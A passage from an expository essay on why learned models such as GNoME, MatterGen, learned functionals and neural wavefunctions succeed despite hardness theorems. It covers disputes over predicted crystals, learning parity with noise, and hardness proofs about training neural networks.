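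Practical simulations approximate the exchange-correlation functional, which introduces an error that nobody can calculate in advance. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) calls the functional the "principal uncontrolled approximation" in these simulations. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, put the typical error in a compound's energy at tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. That is about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable.

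A perfect functional, F, would be hard to compute even if somebody found it. In *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007), Schuch and Verstraete began with a problem about magnetic particles on a grid. The problem is complete for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, so a quantum computer can quickly check a solution but probably can't quickly find one. They converted it into a problem about electrons hopping on a grid, and then into one about ordinary electrons in specially designed electric and magnetic fields. Anyone who could compute F quickly could also quickly find the lowest energy of those electrons, because the rest of the minimisation is easy. A fast and accurate method for computing F could therefore be used to solve every problem in QMA quickly, including every problem in NP.

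Like the proofs about protein folding, this proof does not show that the problems chemists usually face are hard. Its hard cases need a separately chosen magnetic field at every point of the grid, which ordinary materials do not have. It also defines "accurate" to mean that the permitted error shrinks as the number of electrons grows, and Schuch and Verstraete point out that much lower accuracy is usually enough. They also proved that the Hartree–Fock method, an older approximation, is NP-complete in general, yet chemists still use it widely.

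### What learned models approximate

Learned models cut the remaining cost in several ways, and they differ in what they approximate and what they learn from.

An interatomic potential leaves out the electrons altogether. It takes the positions of the atoms and predicts the energy that DFT would give, usually as a sum over atoms:

E ≈ Σ ε(surroundings of atom i)

The function ε is a neural network trained on DFT calculations, and the slope of E gives the force on each atom. Since each term depends only on nearby atoms, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. Pires and colleagues maintain Alexandria, a database of about 15 million DFT calculations that took a decade to build. They have used learned potentials to find the resting positions of the atoms in more than 400 million further structures. Their current potential takes seconds per structure and has an average error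 of 13.6 meV per atom compared with DFT, in addition to DFT's own error.

Learned functionals keep the equations of DFT but replace the exchange-correlation part with a neural network. The network is trained on results from slower wavefunction methods applied to small molecules, so a learned functional could be more accurate than ordinary DFT. Luise, Huang and colleagues introduced Microsoft's Skala in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025). They noted that no learned functional had been widely adopted, partly because accurate training data were scarce. In August 2026 CP2K, a program for simulating molecules and materials, gained a version of Skala for molecules. A month later *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extended it to solids and liquids.

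Neural-network wavefunctions are a direct approach to the exponential wall and need no training data. They use the variational principle, which guarantees that the energy calculated from any trial wavefunction is never below the true lowest energy. A computer can therefore adjust the wavefunction to minimize the energy. Kohn describes how two researchers used the same principle for the hydrogen molecule in 1933. With only 13 adjustable numbers, they calculated that breaking the molecule apart takes 4.70 electronvolts, compared with a measured 4.75.

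A neural network is a much more flexible trial wavefunction. DeepMind's FermiNet, published in 2020, modelled a molecule with 30 electrons using fewer than a million adjustable numbers, while Kohn's formula gives at least 10⁴² for the same molecule. The wavefunctions of real molecules evidently have a lot of structure that his formula doesn't take into account. But the computation still grows as roughly the fourth power of the number of electrons, which makes large molecules impractical.

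Generative models propose new crystals instead of calculating their properties. Microsoft's MatterGen learned the structure of stable crystals from large databases of DFT results. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in stages, much as GenCast does with weather, until it has a plausible crystal. Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner (2023) reported in *MatterGen* that the model's structures were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those of earlier generative models.

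*Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* compared four generative techniques with ion exchange, an older method that swaps chemically similar elements in known compounds. Ion exchange produced more new compounds that were stable, though many closely resembled known ones. The generative models were better at proposing unfamiliar crystal frameworks.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

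The largest claims about AI and materials were about GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for predicting which crystals are stable. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. For example, Pires and colleagues calculate that barium oxide and titanium dioxide release 262 meV per atom when they combine into barium titanate, so barium titanate will not split back into those two. Researchers call the set of stable compounds the convex hull. A compound above the hull tends to break up, and adding a new compound to the database can leave an old one above the hull.

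Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, wrote that the space of possible materials is far too large to sample without guidance. GNoME searched it in repeated rounds:

1. A program altered known crystals by swapping some or all of the atoms of one element for another. Over the whole project this produced more than a billion candidates.
2. A neural network, trained at first on about 69,000 materials, estimated each candidate's energy and discarded those unlikely to be stable.
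3. DFT calculations checked the rest.
4. The results, including the failures, became training data for the next round.

A second procedure started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random structures for each promising formula. Over six rounds, the network's average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom, and the share of its selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. In earlier work, that share was about 1%.

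GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases. Many were no longer stable when also compared with the other new structures, which left 381,000 on the updated convex hull. The hull had previously held about 48,000 compounds. Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

The combinatorial search succeeded, but the 80% measures agreement with DFT, not experiment. A low average error can also be misleading. Materials Project's *Matbench Discovery*, an early paper on a benchmark for such models, explains that most candidates lie close to the boundary between stable and unstable. Even an accurate model can therefore misclassify many of them.

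### Why critics doubted the predictions

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of GNoME compounds that were new, could plausibly exist and might be useful, although they thought the methods promising. About 11% of the roughly 385,000 structures in GNoME's list contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium and plutonium. When Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random, each closely matched a known crystal structure.

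Their most important objection concerned disorder. DFT assigns each atom a definite place, but in real crystals two similar elements often share the same kind of site at random. GNoME lists TbSmSeO₂ as a compound in which terbium and samarium occupy separate sites. Their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so the two elements would almost certainly mix, forming a variant of a known type of crystal.

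The calculations miss this because they describe matter at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, entropy, which measures how many arrangements are possible, favours mixing. When two elements share sites equally, disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C this is 76 meV. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are on such sites, so the reduction averages about 30 meV per atom. The ordered crystal would form at this temperature only if its energy were at least that much lower than the disordered crystal's, which is unlikely when the two elements are so similar.

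Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched crystals that other researchers had made independently. These matches show that some of the predictions are right, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody has tried to make most of the other predicted structures. The team also repeated many of the calculations with a more accurate functional, and 84% of the compounds with two or three elements remained stable.

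### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) appeared on the same day as the GNoME paper. It describes the A-Lab, a Berkeley group's robotic laboratory that makes predicted compounds without human help. Models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and temperature, and robots mix and heat the powders. The laboratory then scans the product with X-rays, and other models identify the crystals it contains. If less than half of the product is the target, the system tries a different route. The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

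In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the A-Lab had mistaken for the predicted ordered ones. The automated analysis had looked for evidence of the target compound without properly ruling out known materials.

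Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction*, published in 2026, that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with four inconclusive. They also removed one target that had been in the training data, which left 36 confirmed successes among 57 targets. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The A-Lab's results are therefore still evidence that robots can make compounds they have no recipe for, but not that they discovered dozens of new ones.

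Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab did not make, 11 involved reactions too slow under the conditions it used. At least one failure seems to come from an error in DFT. The A-Lab tried to make a compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen and kept getting a simpler one, LaMnO₃. DFT puts LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, although chemists have often made it. With a corrected energy for LaMnO₃, the target would no longer be predicted to be stable.

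MatterGen had the same problem with disorder. Microsoft's researchers tried to make one of its predictions, TaCr₂O₆, in the laboratory and obtained a disordered version. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that the structure of this version matches that of a compound first reported in 1971, which was already in MatterGen's reference data. Its composition was also closer to the old compound's than Microsoft's team had thought. Among MatterGen's other published predictions, Juelsholt found no more known compounds, apart from some iron-based oxides that are probably ordered versions of disordered crystals.

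### What laboratories have confirmed

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tested database predictions by a stricter standard in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 three-element compounds that the main databases list as stable or nearly stable, melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, and examined the results with X-rays. A prediction counted as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

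Three compounds passed: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. A fourth, YCoSi₃, had a new structure, but not the predicted one. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and 11 separated into other compounds. The databases sometimes gave conflicting results on stability. One listed Ti₂Pt₈Ge as stable by 45 meV per atom, and another listed it as unstable by 103 meV per atom.

The table compares this result with earlier tests that Di Gianluca and colleagues describe.

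| Targets | Attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 new compounds, ordered as predicted |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | none formed |
| A-Lab oxides and phosphates | 57 | 36 formed, counting partly disordered versions |
| Other database targets | 16 | 7 formed, 6 of them reportedly known already |
| Arc-melted compounds, 2026 | 34 | 3 new compounds, ordered as predicted |

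Success rates for predicted materials ranged from zero to 15 out of 16, so no single rate applies to all of them. The best result came from a family of materials in which chemists already had good intuitions about stability. Arc melting is only one way to make a compound, so some of the compounds that failed in the 2026 work might form by another route.

Machine learning may solve part of the problem. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely a compound is to be disordered. The model gave a probability above 50% to nine of the ten targets that formed disordered versions, and 20% or less to YCoSi₃ and the three successes. It did not help identify the compounds that would separate, since most of those also had low probabilities.

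General-purpose AI agents can now do much of the work that leads up to an experiment. Pires and colleagues connected Claude Opus 5.5 to the Alexandria materials database and asked it for a non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had tried. In under five minutes it rejected one candidate because the ordered crystal would probably become disordered in the furnace. It then proposed Sr₂ZnP₂, which chemists had made once, in 2011, and predicted that the compound would absorb sunlight well. A later DFT calculation supported this prediction, but nobody has tested the compound in a solar cell.

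The same system includes a network of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. Ranking reactions by the energy they release did worse than chance at identifying the ingredients chemists had used, because the most energetic reactions tend to involve substances that are difficult to handle. Confirming that a recipe works takes a laboratory and often weeks, which Pires and colleagues contrast with mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

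Even if a compound exists, it has to perform well in measurements to become a useful material. GNoME's list includes 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which could make safer batteries, but "promising" here means that they passed a set of computational filters.

### Which quantum systems are still out of reach

Quantum computers might simulate quantum systems without an exponential growth in computation, because their own components follow quantum mechanics. In 2019 Google reported that its Sycamore chip, which had 53 two-level components called qubits, had sampled the output of a random circuit in 200 seconds. The company estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task. IBM replied that a supercomputer with enough disk space to store the whole quantum state could finish in two and a half days.

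The physicists Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang later did an equivalent calculation in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors, without storing the state. They represented the circuit as a network of small tables and combined the tables in an order that kept the intermediate results manageable. They could also accept the errors introduced by cutting some links in the network, because the chip was so noisy that only about 0.2% of its output reflected the ideal circuit. Google's argument that the calculation was intractable, based on its estimate of 10,000 years, assumed a slower method than the best one available.

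This approach does not work for every circuit, because the computation it needs still grows exponentially as circuits become larger and deeper, and less noisy chips leave less room for approximation. In December 2024 Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10²⁵ years to match a calculation by its newer Willow chip. That estimate also depends on the classical methods known at the time, but random circuits have little structure that a better method could use.

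The hardest systems to model have strongly correlated electrons, whose movements depend so closely on one another that an average potential describes them badly. Examples include high-temperature superconductors and some magnetic materials. Following many strongly interacting particles over a long time is also difficult, because they become more entangled as they interact. No known method is reliable for all such systems. Machine-learned potentials trained on ordinary DFT reproduce its errors, and the accurate methods that could supply better training data are too slow for large systems. Neural-network wavefunctions don't need such data, but the lowest energy they find is not guaranteed to be the true one.

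## Why do learned approximations succeed where exact methods fail?

Go programs, AlphaFold 2, learned weather models and learned interatomic potentials all do well at tasks where exact calculation is impractical, and their success contradicts no theorem. A typical hardness proof rules out a fast program that gives exact answers on every input with no information beyond the input. Learned systems drop at least one of those requirements. They make errors, they handle only some of the possible inputs, and they start with information that took a lot of computing or laboratory work to obtain. When answers can be checked quickly, they can also generate many candidates and keep those that pass.

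### Accepting errors

Researchers usually judge a learned model h of a function f by its average error on inputs x from some source:

average of |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε

A low average error is a much weaker requirement than exactness, because every answer may be slightly wrong and a few may be badly wrong. If the answers lie between 0 and 1, an average error of 0.01 allows perfect answers on 99% of inputs and completely wrong ones on the other 1%. A superhuman Go program that misjudges one rare kind of position has a similar pattern of errors.

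Tolerating errors doesn't always help, because for some problems even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

### Restricting the inputs

In a promise problem, the inputs are guaranteed to come from a restricted set, and a program only has to be right on that set. For example, SAT is NP-complete if clauses can contain three variables, but a program can solve it in time proportional to the formula's length if no clause contains more than two.

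The restricted sets of inputs that matter in practice, such as the proteins that evolution has kept or the photographs that people take, have no neat definition, so it is hard to prove anything about them. The evidence that they are easy is that programs trained on some examples do well on others, and this evidence may no longer apply if the inputs change.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) gives a reason from physics to expect natural inputs to be manageable. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions of n yes-or-no inputs, and describing a typical one takes at least 2ⁿ bits, which exceeds the number of atoms in the universe when n is above 260. Yet networks with only millions of parameters can classify million-pixel photographs, so the functions people want must be a tiny and unusually simple minority.

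Physical laws tend to combine only a few variables at a time, link only things that are close together, and work the same way everywhere. Lin and colleagues use a microphone that records air pressure to show how much these properties reduce the number of parameters a model needs. For 1,000 successive readings, a probability model in which any two readings can interact has 501,501 parameters. If only neighbouring readings interact, it has about 2,000, and if the same rule also applies at all times, it has only 3. Complicated data also tend to arise through a series of simple steps, which the layers of a deep network can reverse one at a time.

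Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the simple pattern usually disappears if a researcher can observe only some of the variables, or only scrambled combinations of them. Their argument also addresses only whether a small network could represent the function, not whether training would find that network. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) treats the question about training as more important, and looks for the answer in statistical regularities of the data.

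### Why bad inputs can be rare

Noise is another reason a method may seldom meet its worst case. The simplex algorithm is a standard way to solve linear programs, such as those Concorde uses for the travelling salesman problem. It moves between corners of the region of permitted solutions to find better ones. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits exponentially many corners, but it is usually fast in practice.

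Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explained the difference with a new measure of running time:

C(n, σ) = max over inputs x of size n of { average over g of T(x + σg) }

Smoothed analysis measures an algorithm's expected running time when an opponent chooses the worst possible input and small random errors then shift every number in it, with σ setting the amount of noise. With σ = 0 this is ordinary worst-case analysis, and with a very large σ the input is practically random. Spielman and Teng proved that for the simplex algorithm, this expected time grows only polynomially with the input size n and 1/σ. In a shorter overview, they compare the calculation to blurring a graph of running time against input, which flattens narrow peaks. If the numbers in a problem come from imperfect measurements, the input is unlikely to land on a peak.

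Smoothed analysis explains why one method for solving linear programs works well, but it doesn't provide a general way around NP-hardness, since other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time even in the worst case. Its guarantee also doesn't hold when an opponent can set every digit of the input exactly.

### Paying for the computation in advance

Complexity theorists formally model help prepared before the input arrives as non-uniform advice, a string that a program receives along with any input of size n. The same string has to serve every input of that size, and its length can grow only polynomially with n, but the time it took to produce doesn't count. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with such advice. The length limit prevents the advice from simply listing the answers, because there are about 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs.

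The parameters of a trained network play a role similar to that of advice. Training can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, but it is done once, and the same parameters are then used for every input. Parameters differ from advice in two ways. They only have to work on typical inputs, whereas advice has to work for every input of its size. And somebody must be able to find them with real computers and data, whereas advice can be a string that no computer could calculate.

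Even ideal advice is probably not enough to solve NP-complete problems exactly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if it were, a hierarchy of complexity classes that theorists believe are distinct would collapse. Even an expensive training run is therefore unlikely to produce a fast SAT solver that is always right.

### How data can make a hard problem easy

Data can supply answers that a program could not have computed for itself. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by defining BPP/samp, the class of problems that a fast randomised program can solve if it also receives a polynomial number of examples with correct answers. BPP is the same class without the examples.

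A simplified version of the proof that examples can help uses a hidden bit. Suppose each length n has a bit hₙ, and no program can compute hₙ from n. If hₙ is 1, the correct answer is "yes" for strings of length n with an even number of 1s. If hₙ is 0, it is "yes" for strings with an odd number. Without data, no program can answer correctly for every length, because it could then be used to compute hₙ. Given one solved example of length n, a program can count the 1s, work out hₙ and answer correctly for every other string of that length.

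Huang and colleagues also proved that BPP/samp lies inside P/poly, so training data is a form of advice in the technical sense. If the program runs 18n times, each time with fresh examples, and takes a majority vote, its chance of being wrong on any one input of length n is at most e⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, so its chance of being wrong on at least one of them is at most (2/e)ⁿ, which is less than 1. At least one collection of examples and random choices must therefore work for every input, and that collection can serve as the advice.

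Nobody can collect data that is impossible to compute, but an experiment may produce data that an ordinary computer can't calculate efficiently, because nature follows quantum mechanics. If ordinary computers could efficiently simulate every source of data, examples would not make any more problems efficiently solvable. Examples could still save a great deal of work, as the measured protein structures did for AlphaFold 2.

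Huang and colleagues give the example of a quantum process that takes a list of p numbers as input. Its average output has the form

f(x) = Σ Bₖₗ xₖ xₗ

where the sum covers all p² pairs of k and l. Calculating the coefficients Bₖₗ from a description of the process can be very hard. A fast classical method that worked for every such process would make quantum computers no more powerful than ordinary ones, up to polynomial factors. But someone who has measured the output for N different inputs can estimate the coefficients by fitting them to the results. The average error is at most c√(p²/N), where c is a constant, so an error of ε requires a number of examples proportional to p²/ε². If c is 1 and p is 10, an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 examples.

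The fitted model works only for the process that produced the data, and p, the count of numbers in an input, can be enormous. An input that makes full use of 30 qubits has about a billion numbers, so p² is about 10¹⁸, and no laboratory could collect enough examples.

### A guarantee for quantum systems

Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2021), in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems*, proved that a program can learn to predict properties of ground states, the lowest-energy states of quantum systems. Each training example pairs a system's settings, such as the strengths of the forces between particles, with a measurement of its ground state. The measurement examines each particle along a direction chosen at random from three, and yields only a few bits per particle, far less than a full quantum description. To make predictions for new settings, the program combines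 the training measurements, weighting each according to how its settings compare with the new ones.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Each particle interacts only with others nearby.
- The forces vary smoothly with the settings.
- The gap between the lowest energy and the next lowest stays above a fixed amount, however large the system. This keeps all the examples in the same phase of matter.
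- The property of interest is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles.
- The error is an average over the settings, so some predictions can be badly wrong.

The data and computing time needed then grow polynomially with m and at most linearly with the number of particles. No fast classical program could give the same guarantee without data, unless fast randomised programs can solve NP-complete problems.

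The number of examples is polynomial in m only for a fixed error, because it grows as m to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error. If the power were exactly 1/ε, ten settings and an ε of 0.1 would require 10¹⁰ examples, and halving ε would raise that to 10²⁰. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better under the same assumptions, although real materials often have extra regularities that could help. The result also doesn't cover systems whose energy gap closes, as happens at many phase transitions. Producing the training data, by experiment or simulation, may itself be hard.

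### Pairing a guess with a check

If a guess is right with probability p, and making and checking it takes time t, finding a right answer takes t/p on average. For a SAT formula with 100 variables and one solution, a random guess is right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A network that raised this to 1% would need about 100 attempts on average. A program can check each guess quickly and with certainty, so the wrong ones could be discarded.

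The check has to be reliable and take little computation. GNoME checked its crystals mainly with density functional theory, so errors in that theory carried over into the results. Checking one answer may also not show whether a better one exists, as with the tour of the South Korean bars.

### A small problem that resists learning

In learning parity with noise, the task is to find a secret string of n bits, whose 1s mark certain positions, from labeled examples. Each example is a random string of n bits, labeled 0 if it has an even number of 1s in the marked positions and 1 if that number is odd. Random errors flip a fraction η of the labels.

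Without errors this is easy. Each example is a linear equation, and adding equations together cancels the unknowns until the secret appears. With errors, each addition makes the result less reliable. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that the sum of k labels is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵏ

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a single label is right 75% of the time, a sum of two labels 62.5% and a sum of ten 50.05%. Solving for 100 unknowns typically means adding about 50 labels, and a sum that long beats a coin toss by only 2⁻⁵¹. Detecting such a small advantage would take around 10³⁰ sums, about as many as there are possible secrets. Several hundred examples contain enough information to identify the secret almost certainly, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

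Blum and colleagues found a better method, which adds fewer labels by starting with far more examples. For n = 100 it could work like this:

1. Collect about 130 million examples and divide each string into four blocks of 25 bits.
2. Group the strings that have the same last block. In each group, add one string to all the others, which turns their last block into zeros.
3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. Each remaining string is now a sum of eight of the original examples.
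4. Look for the string that consists of a 1 followed by 99 zeros. The sum of its labels is a vote on the first bit of the secret, and it is right about 50.2% of the time.
5. Repeat with new examples until the majority is clear, and find the other bits in the same way.

This takes around 10¹⁴ examples, far less than 10³⁰. But for 1,000 bits, even the best choice of block size needs about 10⁷¹. The time for n bits grows as 2 to a power proportional to n/log n, which is only slightly slower than exponential. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) reports that this method and a variant that uses fewer examples are still the best known after more than 20 years.

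Neural networks have particular trouble with parity because a nearly correct answer looks no better than a wrong one. Two different secrets give the same label for exactly half of all strings, so a guess with 99 of its 100 bits right predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, and the learner can't tell which bits to keep. Blum and colleagues explain that any method that relies only on approximate averages over the examples provably can't learn parities efficiently, even without noise. Ordinary neural-network training works from averages too, so it meets much the same obstacle. Limited memory also makes parities hard to learn. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) cites Ran Raz's proof that a parity learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples.

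Parity also shows why the argument from simple functions is incomplete. The secret is only n bits long, and someone who knows it can build a small network that computes the labels, but training can't easily find this simple function.

Anyone can test a proposed secret by counting how many labels it predicts correctly, but it is harder to certify that no secret fits a set of random labels. Kothari and colleagues gave the first way to do this faster than trying every secret, and it takes roughly as long as the search by Blum and colleagues.

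Nobody has proved that learning parity with noise is hard for every possible method. Papers that rely on its difficulty, such as *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), state it as an assumption. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) notes that the problem resembles learning with errors, which replaces the bits with larger numbers and is the basis of some newer cryptography.

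### When the escape routes close

Cryptographers deliberately remove the patterns that learning depends on, but they sometimes leave some in because structure can make a system more efficient. In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* described a new quantum attack that exploits the algebraic structure of certain schemes. The attack is far from practical, and Anthropic found no improved attack on the unstructured versions.

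Nature can be full of regularities that we lack the data to learn, as with the process of protein folding. Existing data can also lack the necessary information. For example, more records of past weather can't reveal the small errors in today's measurements, so learned weather models have not removed the limit that chaos sets on forecasts.

A low average error is not enough when a task requires guarantees, because any particular answer could still be wrong. An adversary who chooses the inputs makes this worse. If a program fails on 1% of ordinary inputs and somebody learns how to find those inputs, they can make it fail nearly every time, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

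### Questions to ask about a new intractability argument

1. Does the task need an exact or optimal answer, or would a good one do? If a good one would do, is approximation hard too?
2. Where do the inputs come from? Hardness proofs are a better guide to inputs from an adversary or a random-number generator than to inputs from nature.
3. Has evolution, an experiment or an earlier computation already done the difficult part, and can a learner get the results? How fast does the amount of data it needs grow with the size of the problem and the accuracy required?
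4. Can a program check an answer cheaply, and does the check establish everything the user needs to know?
5. Does partial progress show? A learner can improve step by step if a better guess gets a better score, but not if every wrong guess looks the same.
6. Is the hardness a theorem or an assumption? Many lower bounds rested on the exponential time hypothesis until October 2026, when OpenAI refuted it and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) did the same.
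7. At what size does the bound start to matter? An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is practical for n = 30. In the other direction, by Szeider's calculation, OpenAI's SAT algorithm needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses before it improves on exhaustive search.

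## Have proofs that learning or language models must fail held up?

Learned models have got around many hardness results about the tasks they perform, but other proofs concern the learners themselves. In the 1980s researchers proved that training even a tiny neural network is NP-complete. A 2024 paper argued that producing human-like AI from data is intractable, and several other papers derived limits on the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Most of the theorems are correct, but people have drawn much broader conclusions from them than they support.

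### Training a three-node network

Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* describes a network in which n inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two hidden nodes, which feed one output node. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The paper proves that deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit a given set of training examples is NP-complete, even if the number of examples is only proportional to n.

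Blum and Rivest's proof starts from set splitting, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some items can be divided into two teams so that no group on a given list is entirely on one team. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can put item 2 on one team and items 1 and 3 on the other. They turn each item into a negative example with a single 1 (100, 010 and 001). Each group becomes a positive example with 1s for its members (110 and 011), and 000 is also positive.

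Suppose a hidden node switches on when its weighted sum is below −½, and the network answers "negative" if either node is on. Every item must then switch on at least one node, which divides the items into two teams. If a whole group were on one team, each of its members would have a weight below −½ at the same node. Those weights would also add up to less than −½, so the node would switch on and the network would wrongly answer "negative" to the group's positive example. Weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid split. In this case, the weights can be (3, −1, 3) for one node and (−1, 3, −1) for the other. Six more examples, with three extra inputs, prevent the output node from combining the hidden nodes in any other way.

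Blum and Rivest took the theorem as evidence that training neural networks is intrinsically difficult. They expected methods that process one example at a time, such as backpropagation, to run slowly. But they pointed out that a training problem that is hard for one network might be easy for another. Their example changes the output node so that it computes whether the two hidden nodes disagree. Training this network is still NP-complete in a version that allows three-valued inputs. However, a single node that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any examples that this network can, and linear programming finds that node's weights in polynomial time.

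### Why larger networks were easier to train

Gradient descent trains modern networks by repeatedly changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work with threshold nodes, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Researchers replaced the threshold with functions that change gradually, which made gradient descent possible, but training can still be intractable in the worst case. DasGupta (1994) noted that training is trivial with certain smooth functions, but proved it NP-complete with a function made of straight segments. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) gives similar results for the function max(0, z), which is common in modern networks.

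The size of the network made more difference. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, considered a network whose last hidden layer has at least as many nodes as there are training examples. If we choose all the earlier weights at random and leave them fixed, only the output weights W remain to be found:

WZ = Y

Each column of Z holds the hidden nodes' outputs for one example, and Y holds the correct answers. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 hidden nodes, each output gives 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which almost always have a solution that a computer can find quickly. Such a network would only memorise its examples, so the argument doesn't explain why large networks also predict new data well. But it suggests that training becomes easier as the network grows, which Livni and colleagues also found in experiments.

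The 1980s theorem is about finding the weights of one particular small network, but users want good predictions and don't mind which network makes them. Theorists call the task improper learning when the learner may produce any kind of program that predicts well. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, even an improper learner can't efficiently learn every set of data that a small two-layer network could generate.

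Those hard cases seem to need special construction. In the experiments for *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (2022), which used data generated by networks with random weights, gradient descent reached a small average error with a number of examples almost proportional to the number of inputs and hidden nodes. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar count Blum and Rivest's theorem among the formal barriers that early AI faced, but stress that it concerns only the worst case. The theorem failed as a forecast that training would be impractically slow. Nobody has proved that gradient descent must succeed on natural data, so the evidence that it does is almost entirely experimental.

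### The claim that human-like AI is intractable to learn

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, made a much broader claim. They said they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They concluded that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that current systems are at best "decoys".

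They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and free use of any machine-learning method, present or future. If her task is intractable even under these conditions, they argue, it must be at least as hard for real engineers. They call the task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with a behaviour b. She must find a program, no longer than a given limit, for an algorithm A that satisfies

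Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all behaviours, Bₛ contains those a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This is a very low standard. If 2 out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 2% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. She needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

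The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be hard in 2022. It supplies random pairs (x, y), where y is a single bit, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some short program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve it as follows:

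1. Give the pairs to the learning method, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on new pairs. Detecting an advantage of ε over a coin toss takes about 1/ε² of them, which is a manageable number.
3. If the program beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If many attempts all fail, there is almost certainly none.

Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast learning method of this kind would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP, which hardly any theorist thinks possible.

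### Guerzhoy's objection

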